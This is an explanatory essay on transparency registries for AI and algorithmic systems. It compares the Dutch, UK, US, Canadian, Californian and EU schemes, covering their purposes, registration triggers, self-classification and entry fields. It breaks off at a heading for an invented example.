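# Transparency registries for AI systems and datasets: purposes, design and evidence

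## What AI registries are and what they are meant to do

An AI registry is a standing, structured list of AI systems, uses, models or datasets that people other than the registrant can consult. Public bodies run most registries, and many cover only the government's own software. Each entry has set fields for details such as the system's purpose, the organisation responsible for it and the data it processes.

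The Dutch government's national Algorithm Register has an entry called *Passport alerts*, which describes how DUO, the agency that collects student loans, selects debtors to whom the state may refuse a new passport. Software selects Dutch nationals who are at least €5,000 in arrears and have no known address in the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Because more people may meet these criteria than DUO's staff can handle, the software also ranks them by whether they hold a Dutch passport and when it expires. A member of staff then assesses each case, and the agency that keeps the list of passport alerts makes a final check. The entry also gives the legal basis (Article 22 of the Passport Act), the start date (December 2016), an email address and two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on human rights. DUO last changed the entry on 30 June 2026.

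This system applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. A fixed rule can leave someone without a passport just as a trained model can, and the Dutch and British registries list both kinds of system.

### Registries and their neighbours

Definitions of AI registries vary in breadth. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe registries as databases in which organisations document and disclose information about algorithmic systems they have developed or deployed. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, quote Murad's narrower definition, "a log of algorithmic decision making systems used by a public authority", with some direct impact on citizens. The broader definition fits current practice better because Murad's excludes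 China's filing system, in which companies register.

In a model card, a developer describes a single model's intended use, performance and limits. Registries extend documentation from single systems to whole portfolios, according to Das and Guha (2026) in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. This helps people who do not yet know what to look for. For example, Britain's Department for Work & Pensions runs a tool that reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags senders who may need urgent help, for instance because they write of suicide. The tool uses BART, a language model from Facebook AI. The department discloses this in its entry in the UK repository, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, but BART's own public documentation does not mention that the model is used to sort benefit claimants' letters.

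An AI registry lists systems whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident database has one record per event, such as a wrongful arrest or a malfunction, written after the harm. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to link the two so that regulators could trace a reported harm to a particular system.

The distinction between a registry and a licence, which grants permission, is less clear. A British ministry may still run a tool it has not registered, but a company in China may not lawfully launch a covered service without a filing number. The Chinese scheme is therefore both a registry and something close to a licence.

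In the laws and templates, the provider is whoever develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses one in its own work. The ministry is the deployer of the letter scanner, while most of the developers came from the consultancy Accenture and worked under the ministry's project managers. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system is one in a listed sensitive area or product class that carries extra duties. A tier is a level of detail or of access. The UK template has two tiers of detail. An official told the Open Government Partnership that tier one is a concise account of what a tool does and why, and that tier two covers technical specifications, data, risks and procurement. The EU database has tiers of access, with systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public.

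### How registries spread

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched the first city registries on 28 September 2020, with five entries in Helsinki's and three in Amsterdam's. Saidot, a Finnish company, supplied the platform for both. In December 2020, a US presidential order required federal agencies to inventory their own AI uses.

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template with a public repository, in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the standard against a background of scandals, including the 2020 use of an algorithm that estimated school exam grades and favoured pupils at private schools. The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording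 Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* dates the policy on its exact scope to that December. This gap may be why some accounts date the requirement to 2024 and others to 2025.

In 2022, China required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, which published the first list of approved filings that August. Later rules extended the requirement to generative AI. The Dutch national registry opened on 21 December 2022 (Bits of Freedom, 2025). Two months later, the responsible minister promised that it would cover all government algorithms by the end of 2023, but filing was still voluntary in 2026. The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk systems. Canada released a federal registry in November 2025, with 409 systems by the count in *Bureaucratic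 Silences* (2026).

Peljto and colleagues cite an international survey that had found 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024. Das and Guha report that 35 of the 36 countries in an OECD survey used AI somewhere in government, but only three had mandatory repositories and ten had optional ones. Later registries did not settle on a common form. When Das and Guha compared the fields of national registries and international collections pair by pair, the overlap averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of fields. Registries founded within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than the rest. One plausible reason is that their founders wanted different things from them.

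### Who is supposed to read them, and what should follow

Official statements of purpose are long, and the goals in them tend to overlap. The Dutch government lists seven goals on the Algorithm Register's website, with trust in government first. A proposal for a German registry, which Peljto and colleagues turned into an audit checklist, names five target groups and five primary goals for a single database. Most of these goals depend on someone reading an entry and acting on it, so it helps to consider each group of readers separately.

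A debtor whom DUO has flagged could look up the passport entry, see the €5,000 threshold and object that the debt is smaller, or that DUO has had a Dutch address on file all along. To do so, the debtor has to know that software played a part, find the right entry, understand it and have somewhere to take the objection. The registry helps mainly with finding and understanding the entry. Even then, *Beyond transparency*, an article in the consultancy KPMG's magazine *Compact*, notes that individuals want to know why their own request failed, which no general description can tell them. A 2016 French law requires authorities to notify people of automation in decisions about them and let them appeal to a human reviewer, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). In the Netherlands, Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people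 who help others with digital matters, advises them to look up the algorithm that affected their client. Few registries have a field for appeals. Das and Guha found one only in the US inventory, though the UK template has one too. For the letter scanner, the ministry filled it with "N/A", saying that the tool does not affect anyone's benefit.

Journalists and researchers use registries to find out which systems exist, so that they can request documents, run tests and publish. Sanders and Schneier read the US inventory of April 2026 this way. Among its 3,611 uses, they picked out a health department tool that scans grant applications for ideological fit with the administration, and a planned system for estimating which new federal prisoners are likely to misbehave. They complained that descriptions are typically one sentence long. This is a serious problem for a person contesting a decision,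 but a smaller one for an investigator, because one sentence can be enough to start an investigation. Brief entries can also reveal trends when read together. Pi and colleagues tracked the growth of generative AI in China, and its spread across firms, from a public list that gives little more than a name, a category, a company and a purpose for each algorithm.

Regulators have too few inspectors to check every AI system. A registry lets them sort systems by risk, inspect the riskiest first and impose penalties for any breaches they find. The *Compact* article favours this kind of structured supervision over general public scrutiny, which it argues may miss some high-risk algorithms entirely. This depends on which organisations register. If registration is voluntary, inspectors start with the organisations that least object to being inspected. Pi and colleagues therefore tie a registry's value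 for oversight to mandatory filing, verification and consequences for non-compliance.

The argument that registries help buyers is the least developed. In principle, a public body that needs software could use a registry to see what others have bought, from whom and how well it works, and so choose better. Suppliers would then have a reason to improve. The UK guidance lists procurement among its aims, but the aim is to tell suppliers what transparency the government will expect of them. The letter-scanner entry is closer to what a buyer needs, because it gives the supplier, the type of contract and the alternatives the ministry considered. However, the ministry names the performance measures it used in testing but gives no scores, so another department could not compare the tool's performance with a rival's.

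Registries can also help the organisations that fill them in, even if no outsider reads them. An organisation has to find out which systems it runs before it can register them, and according to *Compact* many struggle to do so. Someone then has to take responsibility for each system and write down its legal basis and risks, and may discover that there is no good answer. Banks have long kept inventories of their financial models for such reasons. In the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the British government says that the records departments published by the end of 2025 give it "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, although these covered only the tools identified by March 2025. In interview research in the Netherlands, cited by Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" and found that it made civil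 servants reflect on whether a system was justified.

Trust is the first aim on both the Dutch and the British lists, but the reasoning that links it to a registry is the weakest. People are supposed to see that the government is open about its algorithms, conclude that it uses them responsibly, and trust it more. That conclusion may be wrong, and a registry that reveals bad systems ought to lower trust in those systems. Pi and colleagues cite earlier research in which transparency reassured people without good reason. An organisation that writes its entries to win trust also has a motive to leave out the information that journalists and regulators need.

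### One list for several readers

These purposes call for different designs. *Compact* distinguishes a registry's width (the range of algorithms it covers) from its depth (the detail it gives on each) and argues that the purpose should determine both. According to Dutch research cited in the article, citizens mostly want to know about privacy, human control and the reasons for using an algorithm, explained in plain language. A data scientist checking a colleague's model needs technical terms, and regulators may need documents that a company would not publish. A researcher counting systems across government would prefer a complete, machine-readable list to more detail on each system.

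Readers also need registry entries at different times. The German proposal covers only systems that are or have been in operation, because only those can have produced a decision to contest. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and its partners want entries before deployment, because residents can hardly influence a choice the authority has already made.

The UK's two tiers are meant to serve several of these readers at once, with a summary for the public and a technical record for specialists. But every extra field takes work to complete. *Compact* estimates that collecting and enriching the information will take several days per algorithm, and when a registry is voluntary, that much work gives officials a reason not to take part.

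### The dispute over Amsterdam and Helsinki

Scholars were already debating who gains from registries when the first two held only eight entries between them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed both in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), published within weeks of the launch. He liked that the cities presented AI as an ordinary utility for tasks such as parking and maintenance reports, which existing standards of city government could cover. He also thought other cities could easily copy the idea. His boldest claim was that registries improve what officials do even if nobody reads the entries, because someone might be watching. He was more cautious about trust, which he thought also required accountability and a say for residents while a service is still being planned.

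Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen (2021), who had both done fieldwork on Dutch digital policy, disagreed with most of this in *Dutch Comfort*. They began with what the registries left out. The entries covered chatbots, parking control and the sorting of complaints about public space, but not welfare or policing, where algorithms had done the most damage. A Dutch court had recently ruled against a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and the cabinet had fallen in 2021 after the tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud with the help of automated systems. Amsterdam listed a trial of crowd monitoring, but not the police's tests of facial recognition in the same places. The city later removed the crowd-monitoring entry from the registry's homepage without a clear explanation.

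From this they argued that a list of harmless systems makes government AI as a whole look harmless. They called this "ethics theater", after security theater, the visible checks that make nobody safer. They also rejected the idea that public scrutiny is enough, because in practice it falls to a few overworked experts, campaigners and reporters. Their deeper objection was that a list of systems already in use leaves out the question of whether a city should use AI for the task at all.

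Cath and Jansen make the stronger case on deterrence, at least for voluntary registries, because an official who fears public scrutiny can leave a system out. DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* puts the number of AI projects in the two cities at more than thirty, compared with eight registry entries at launch, though some of those projects may not yet have been in use. Cath and Jansen's evidence that registries display only harmless systems is weaker. Eight entries in a first year are a small sample, and the cities had said they would add the rest. One of Amsterdam's three entries was also hardly harmless to the people it assessed, since it estimated how likely they were to be illegally letting their homes to tourists.

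Cath and Jansen also doubted that the most sensitive systems would ever be listed. The later, broader Dutch national registry has partly proved them wrong, since it includes DUO's passport alerts and the foreign ministry's profiling of applicants for short-stay visas. The public learned of the dispute over the visa system from the press. In April 2023 the newspaper NRC and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports used leaked documents to describe what Dutch News' *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023) called a secret and potentially illegal algorithm. In the March 2025 version of the Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision*, the ministry filed the system under "impactful algorithms" but described its impact as "minimal", because the algorithm is never itself a ground for refusing a visa. The ministry marked the data protection assessment as not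 public and did not mention that its own privacy chief had recommended dropping the system.

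## Which systems must be registered

The Dutch foreign ministry decided for itself whether to register its visa system and how to rate the seriousness of the system's effects. Most registries leave organisations some of this freedom. The amount depends on the trigger, meaning the rules for when an organisation has to file an entry.

Whoever writes a registration trigger decides whether the registry will list whole systems, single uses of a system or the models inside them, and whether the developer or the user must file. They also define AI, and usually set a risk threshold and exempt some fields, such as defence. Someone then has to apply these rules to a particular piece of software, and that person nearly always works for the organisation that built or uses it. A system can be excluded at any of these steps. For example, if its owner concludes that it is not AI, nobody assesses its risk.

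The Dutch passport alerts and the British letter scanner show how early a system can fall outside the EU's registration requirement. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, this includes software that reasons from facts and rules encoded by human experts. But a recital in the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. DUO's passport alert software uses fixed criteria and looks like such a program. If so, it needs no entry in the EU database, although it has one in the Dutch registry. The letter scanner runs on a language model and is clearly AI. If a ministry in an EU country used it, it would probably still need no entry, because the Act does not treat sorting letters by urgency as a sensitive use.

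### What the EU rule covers

Annex III of the Act lists those uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The employment area, for example, includes tools that filter job applications. Most AI systems are not on the list. According to an estimate from when the Commission was preparing the Act, 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

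The European Commission's *Article 49* gives the current wording of the duty to register. The provider of a high-risk Annex III system must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. A public authority that wants to use the system must then select it in the database and register the use. EU institutions and anyone acting for a public body have the same duty, but private deployers do not. If a city council and a bank buy the same program for filtering job applications, the database will show the product and the council's use of it. An applicant rejected by the bank could learn from the database that the program exists, but not that the bank used it.

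Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic, go into national registries instead of the EU database. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under the Act, but it is not registered there. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database's test site limit registration to systems covered by Annex III. Because the database leaves out private deployers and medical devices, it cannot provide the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" promised on the site's front page, the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

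### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), it does so if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
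- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, for example in a teacher's marking, without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the file.

A system that profiles individual people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

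The provider decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk requirements, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale. The exemption matters to providers because high-risk systems need a risk management system, logs, controls on data quality and human oversight. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and show it to national authorities on request. Under Article 49(2), it must also register the system in the same database as the high-risk ones, so there is a public record of the exemption.

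Open-source software may be an exception. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. So it seems that a provider who judges an open-source tool not to be high-risk need not register it, but the seller of an identical proprietary tool must.

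In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register exempted systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is meant to make the Act easier to comply with. The Commission presented the change as a lighter burden for systems that work in high-risk areas but perform tasks that are not high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, agreed, calling the change a relief from a disproportionate burden because these systems pose no significant risk. This argument assumes that the provider was right to conclude that its system is exempt, but the purpose of the entry is to let others check that conclusion.

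*A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected, arguing that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

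Parliament and the Council dropped the proposal in their negotiations, the law firm Freshfields reported. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, likewise wrote that providers must register even if they consider their systems exempt. In the preamble to the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators call the registration of exempted systems crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but ask for simpler entries. They therefore deleted two of the nine points that providers of these systems had to supply. The original wording is in *Annex II*, from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe. The deleted points were point 7, a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9, a list of the member states where it was available.

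The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still lists contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, its status and the condition in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies, but no longer the summary of grounds for relying on it. Suppose a company sells software that copies qualifications and dates from job applications into a table, and registers it as preparatory work. If the software also scores the applicants, it is profiling them and the exemption fails. The summary would have let a reader compare the company's reasoning with its sales brochure. For instance, the company might have written that recruiters read every application in full, which a recruiter could confirm or deny. Now the reader sees the stated purpose and the condition, and has to guess why the company thinks the condition applies. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, but applicants, journalists and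 competitors cannot.

Without the list of countries, a Portuguese regulator or trade union cannot use the database to find the exempted systems on sale in Portugal. This affects enforcement as well as public scrutiny, because Article 80 of the Act lets national authorities use the database when they check whether providers have classified their systems correctly. To check exempted systems on its own market, an authority must first ask providers which ones are there. Providers of high-risk systems still have to list the countries. The legislators also overlooked Article 49(4), on entries closed to the public, which still requires the information in point 9, although that point no longer exists.

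### A duty that may already apply

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. They postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Article 113 defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the general duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 49 is in Section 5, which the amended Article 113 does not list, so it still applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The same date applies to Article 71, which is in another chapter and requires the Commission to set up the database (European Commission, *Article 71*).

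Read literally, the AI Act has required providers and public deployers to register since August 2026, but they have had nowhere to do so. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), published by the news outlet Euractiv on 28 July, reported that the Commission would not establish the database until the second half of 2027. It also noted that legislators had not postponed the article on registration, which could mean that companies still had to register by 2 August. A site for the database exists, but it is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". In August 2026 its front page had only a welcome text, which already called it the official database.

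The Commission's general FAQ gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the duties on Annex III systems and lists registration among the duties of high-risk providers. This suggests that the Commission considers registration postponed too, although the FAQ does not discuss the separate position of Article 49.

There are good arguments for the Commission's apparent reading. Article 49(1) applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is itself deferred. A provider would also struggle to complete the entry, because it has to attach an EU declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements, which do not yet apply. But the same sentence of Article 113 exempts a single paragraph, Article 6(5), from the delay, and the legislators could have removed all doubt by adding a section number too. The Commission's apparent reading is more workable but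 depends on inference, while the wording of Article 113 supports the literal reading.

The largest fines for not registering seem to apply only from December 2027. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover are for breaches of specific articles. The relevant article for providers is Article 16, which requires them to comply with Article 49(1), and for public deployers it is Article 26. Both articles are in Section 3, so they are deferred. A general clause also requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. A country could in theory use it to punish a breach of Article 49 earlier, though a fine for not registering would make little sense while the database has not opened.

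Failing to register an exempted system carries less risk even after 2027. Article 16 refers only to Article 49(1), the duty for high-risk systems, so the penalty for ignoring Article 49(2), the duty for exempted systems, will depend on each country's rules under the general clause. A provider faces the Act's own fines if an authority finds that it misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements, but the authority first has to know that the system exists.

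A related rule will leave a longer-lasting gap in the database. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a program in November 2027 that filters job applications, sell it unchanged for years and never register it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the timetable rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those systems have the most obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the database should eventually be more complete for government than for business.

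### The American test: a principal basis for a decision

The US federal inventory includes AI uses regardless of risk, but does not cover the Department of Defense or parts of the intelligence community. Civilian agencies list planned, trial, active and retired uses, then decide which are high-impact. They must apply minimum risk management practices, such as an impact assessment, to high-impact uses or stop those uses. An agency that wants to avoid these duties can therefore list a use but argue that it is not high-impact.

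The label depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The planned tool for estimating which new federal prisoners are likely to misbehave shows why this test is hard to apply. An officer might see the tool's score, read the prisoner's file, hold an interview and then choose a security level. If officers nearly always follow the score, it is the principal basis in practice, but the prison service can truthfully describe it as one input among several. The Dutch foreign ministry made a similar argument about its visa algorithm.

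Federal policy lists kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they determine otherwise. In the 2025 inventory, agencies labelled about 430 uses high-impact, or 12% of the total, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop. They presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then determined that they were not.

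Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these decisions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis. She called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She pointed out that high-impact systems usually inform a person's decision, so it can be very hard to tell whether the software is the principal basis. It would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

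The 110 decisions do not prove evasion. Some of the uses may really be marginal, and a presumption has to be rebuttable, or it would be a fixed rule. NASA told FedScoop that it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found after assessment that they did not meet the criteria. The number does show how much of the classification depends on one phrase. These uses stay in the inventory in their own category, so outsiders at least know which decisions to question.

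NASA's reported total rose after a different rule changed, from 18 uses for 2024 to 425 for 2025, which accounted for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A spokeswoman said that NASA's strategy and actual use had not changed much, but that the agency had started to report research and development uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its earlier list. Basic and applied research is generally exempt unless it aims to create an application for the agency's own use, and NASA, which has many researchers, could apply that exemption narrowly or broadly. The Department of Energy had a similar jump in 2023, which it attributed to clearer guidance on what counted as research and development. Its total fell the following year and then more than quadrupled to 340.

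NASA's new entries did not reflect rapid adoption. They made science the most common category in the federal inventory, ahead of administration, IT and law enforcement. A broader registration requirement produces a more complete list, but readers then have more trouble finding the systems that make decisions about people among those that, for example, analyse telescope images.

### Britain and California

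The British government's scope policy of December 2024 uses a broader test of influence. Central departments must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public. The duty extends to arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or regularly deal with the public. Local councils and police forces may use the template but do not have to. Departments can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security.

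The "significantly influences" test is easier to meet than the "principal basis" test. A score that regularly sways an official would count in Britain, even if the official also reads the file. A chatbot counts because it interacts with the public, whether or not it makes decisions. Because the policy covers algorithmic tools in general, a department cannot avoid registration by arguing that a simple scoring formula is not AI. It can still conclude that the formula's influence is not significant, and the public then sees no entry and no record of the reasoning.

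A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. Its broad definition covers systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions on housing, employment, health care and criminal justice. In 2025 the news outlet CalMatters reported that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and that none had declared such a system. As counterexamples, CalMatters cited the scores the prison system uses to estimate whether inmates will reoffend and the software the state's employment department had used to flag unemployment claims as possible fraud.

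A system that scores inmates' risk of reoffending seems to fit the law's definition if staff use the scores to make decisions about inmates. Agencies may have read "assist" narrowly, or the people who answered may not have known which systems their colleagues were using. The technology department relied on what the agencies reported, so it could not tell whether an agency that reported no systems actually had none. The blank inventory also gave outside readers no information to check, and CalMatters could challenge it only because it already knew of some systems from other sources.

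The four schemes leave different traces when registrants decide that the main test does not apply to them.

| Registry | What it lists | Main test | What remains if the registrant says the test is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Annex III systems, and public bodies' uses of them | Significant risk of harm, including material influence on decisions | A shorter entry with the exemption relied on |
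| US federal inventory | Most AI uses in civilian agencies | Principal basis for a significant decision | The entry, without the high-impact label |
| UK repository | Algorithmic tools in central government | Significant influence on a decision, or direct contact with the public | Nothing |
| California inventory | High-risk automated decision systems | Assisting or replacing human discretion in a significant decision | Nothing |

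### Who should decide

Critics of self-classification tend to overlook its practical advantages. Under the EU rule, a system's class depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The provider also knows what the software does with its input, while an official would have to learn this from the provider's own documents. If authorities had to classify every product before it went on sale, they would spend most of their time on harmless ones, and small companies would have to wait for a decision. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities, so a prior approval requirement would have started even later.

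The argument against self-assessment is that the organisation that knows the system best also has the most to gain from a particular answer. For an EU provider, the answer determines whether it has to build a risk management system and arrange human oversight. For a US agency, it determines whether the agency must either meet extra requirements for a use or stop it. The tests rely on vague terms such as "materially", "significantly" and "principal", so an organisation can get the answer it wants without lying, by resolving each doubt in its own favour. An honest official with little time may reach the same result by accepting a supplier's description.

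The American and Californian evidence is suggestive but limited, because the figures show how organisations classified their own systems and there is no independent classification to compare them with. California's zero is the hardest to explain innocently, since the law's definition is broad and reporters could name systems that appeared to meet it. The 110 American cases are more ambiguous, and someone would have to watch how staff use each output to settle them, because neither the inventory nor the agency's own label shows this.

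Both sides of the dispute over Article 49(2) accepted that companies may classify their own systems. They disagreed about whether a provider should have to announce its decision. The argument that this would burden providers is weak, because they must still write a full assessment before the system goes on sale, and a short public summary of it would have added little work. The Commission's wish to spare companies a second form is easier to defend for the list of countries, which a provider has to update as it enters new markets.

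Even the original Article 49(2) would have applied only to a provider who accepts that a system is on the Annex III list and then claims an exemption. A provider who concludes that its product is not AI, or that Annex III does not mention it, registers nothing and has no duty under that article to explain why. A company that wants to avoid attention would do better to make one of those arguments. To catch it, an authority has to start with information from outside the database, such as a complaint, a press report or the product's own advertising.

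## What an entry contains and who may read it

The form an organisation fills in to register a system determines much of what outsiders can learn about the system, because organisations have little reason to add facts for which there is no field.

Readers may want to know what the system is and who is responsible for it (identity), what it is for (purpose) and which law permits it (legal basis). They may also want to know what information it uses (data), how it turns that information into a result (operating logic) and how often the result is right (performance). They may need to know what staff do with the result (human oversight), what harm the organisation foresaw (risk assessment), whether the system is in use (status) and whom to ask about it (contact). The table compares five forms on these points, as well as on complaint routes and cost. A, B and C are the three sections of the EU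 form.

| | EU database | UK template | Dutch standard | US inventory, 2025 | Canadian register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required (A, B, C) | Required | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Required (A, B) | Required | Short description required | Yes | Yes |
| Legal basis | No | No | Link, gap shown if blank | No | No |
| Data | Required (A) | Required | Gap shown if blank | Yes | Yes |
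| Operating logic | Required, in brief (A) | Required | Yes | Type of AI and outputs | Capabilities |
| Performance and error rates | Only in attached instructions (A) | Required, but no set measure | No | Whether tested, high-impact only | "Results", but no set measure |
| Human oversight | Only in attached instructions (A) | Required | Gap shown if blank | Staff training, high-impact only | No |
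| Risk assessment | Summaries required (C) | Required | Gap shown if blank | High-impact only | No |
| Status | Required (A, B) | Required | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Contact | Required (A, B, C) | Required | Required | Yes | No |
| Complaint or appeal route | No | Required, or a reason for its absence | No | Whether one exists, high-impact only | No |
| Cost | No | No | No | No | No |

"Required" means something different in each column. In the EU, it means a legal duty under Annex VIII of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 amendments. In Britain, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for the template, tells the person in charge of an entry to complete every section. No Dutch field is required by law, but the registry publishes an entry only if six basic fields are filled in, according to MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard*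 (2024), the Dutch interior ministry's guide to its form.

For the US and Canada, "yes" means only that the field exists. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires different fields depending on the stage and risk of each AI use. The Canadian column uses the list of fields in *Bureaucratic Silences*, some of which Canadian agencies left blank.

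### The EU's three forms

Annex VIII has a separate list of fields for each kind of registrant:

- **Section A**, for providers of high-risk systems, has 13 points. The first three are contact details for the provider, for anyone filing on its behalf and for its authorised representative. The next four are the trade name, the intended purpose and functions, a "basic and concise" description of the data and operating logic, and the system's status. Then come the details of any certificate from an outside assessor, a scan of that certificate, the member states where the system is available, the EU declaration of conformity, the instructions for use and an optional web link.
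- **Section B**, for providers who claim that their system is exempt from the high-risk class, now has seven points: the same three sets of contact details, the name, the purpose, the condition relied on and the status.
- **Section C**, for public bodies that use a high-risk system, has five points: the body's contact details, those of the person filing, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of two assessments, one on fundamental rights and one, where applicable, on data protection.

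A reader who wants to understand how a public body uses a system therefore has to combine two entries. The provider describes the product in one, and the public body reports in the other that it uses the product and what its assessments found. Section C has no field for when the public body started using the system or whether it still does. Section A gives the product's status, but the product may stay on the market long after a city has stopped using it. Public bodies have to keep their information up to date, so a city that stops using a system should presumably withdraw its entry, but the record of past use may then disappear.

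The most informative part of an EU entry is likely to be the attached instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires them to state how accurate the system is and describe the measures for human oversight, and the entry has no separate field for either. The accuracy figures come from the provider's tests, and the system may do better or worse on a particular city's data.

### Error rates, appeals and cost

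The UK template is the only one of the five with a field for model performance. Its guidance suggests measures and asks for any comparison between groups of people, but leaves the choice to the registrant. A registrant can fill in this field while disclosing little, as in the letter-scanner entry, which names measures but gives no scores.

The US form has nine extra fields for fully deployed high-impact uses, and seven of them are multiple choice. An agency indicates whether it tested the system before deployment, whether anyone reviewed it independently, whether it has a fail-safe and whether affected people can appeal. It can answer all seven without disclosing any test results. Someone who wants to appeal learns that a process exists but not how to start it. The agency answers only one of the nine fields, on the use's potential impacts, in its own words.

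The Dutch form has no field for performance or appeals, although people must be able to use the contact address to ask how the algorithm affects them. Some of this information may appear under "considerations", where organisations weigh advantages against disadvantages. MinBZK illustrates this field with cars that scan parked vehicles to check whether drivers have paid. In its sample answer, the cars' speed and the staff savings justify a higher chance of wrong fines, and drivers can always object. An organisation that followed this example would admit that its system makes more mistakes than people do, but would not have to give an error rate.

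The Dutch registry also handles blank fields in an unusual way. If an organisation skips the field on human intervention, risk management or data, the website displays a notice that it was not filled in. Other blank fields are left off the page, including the one for explaining why an organisation did not carry out an impact assessment. A notice would be especially useful there, because a reader could ask the organisation for its reason.

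*Bureaucratic Silences* found that Canada's AI register gives many details about technical capabilities and developers but few about staff discretion, training or how agencies deal with uncertain results. The researchers argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" instead of as decisions that people can contest. They also found that 86% of the listed systems were for internal use, and an appeal field would have little purpose for some of these. But internal software can still shape decisions about the public, and the government promised more than it delivered. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* says the register will include how models were trained, success metrics, and the detection and mitigation of bias. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and the government consulted the public on improvements from January to March. In *Canada's proposed AI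 Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa pointed to the UK's standard list of fields as an example.

None of the five forms has a field for cost. The UK and US forms have a field for expected benefits, so a department can report that a tool will save staff time without giving its price. The UK form comes closest to covering cost, with fields for the supplier, the procurement procedure and the alternatives the department considered.

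### An invented example: scoring benefit claims

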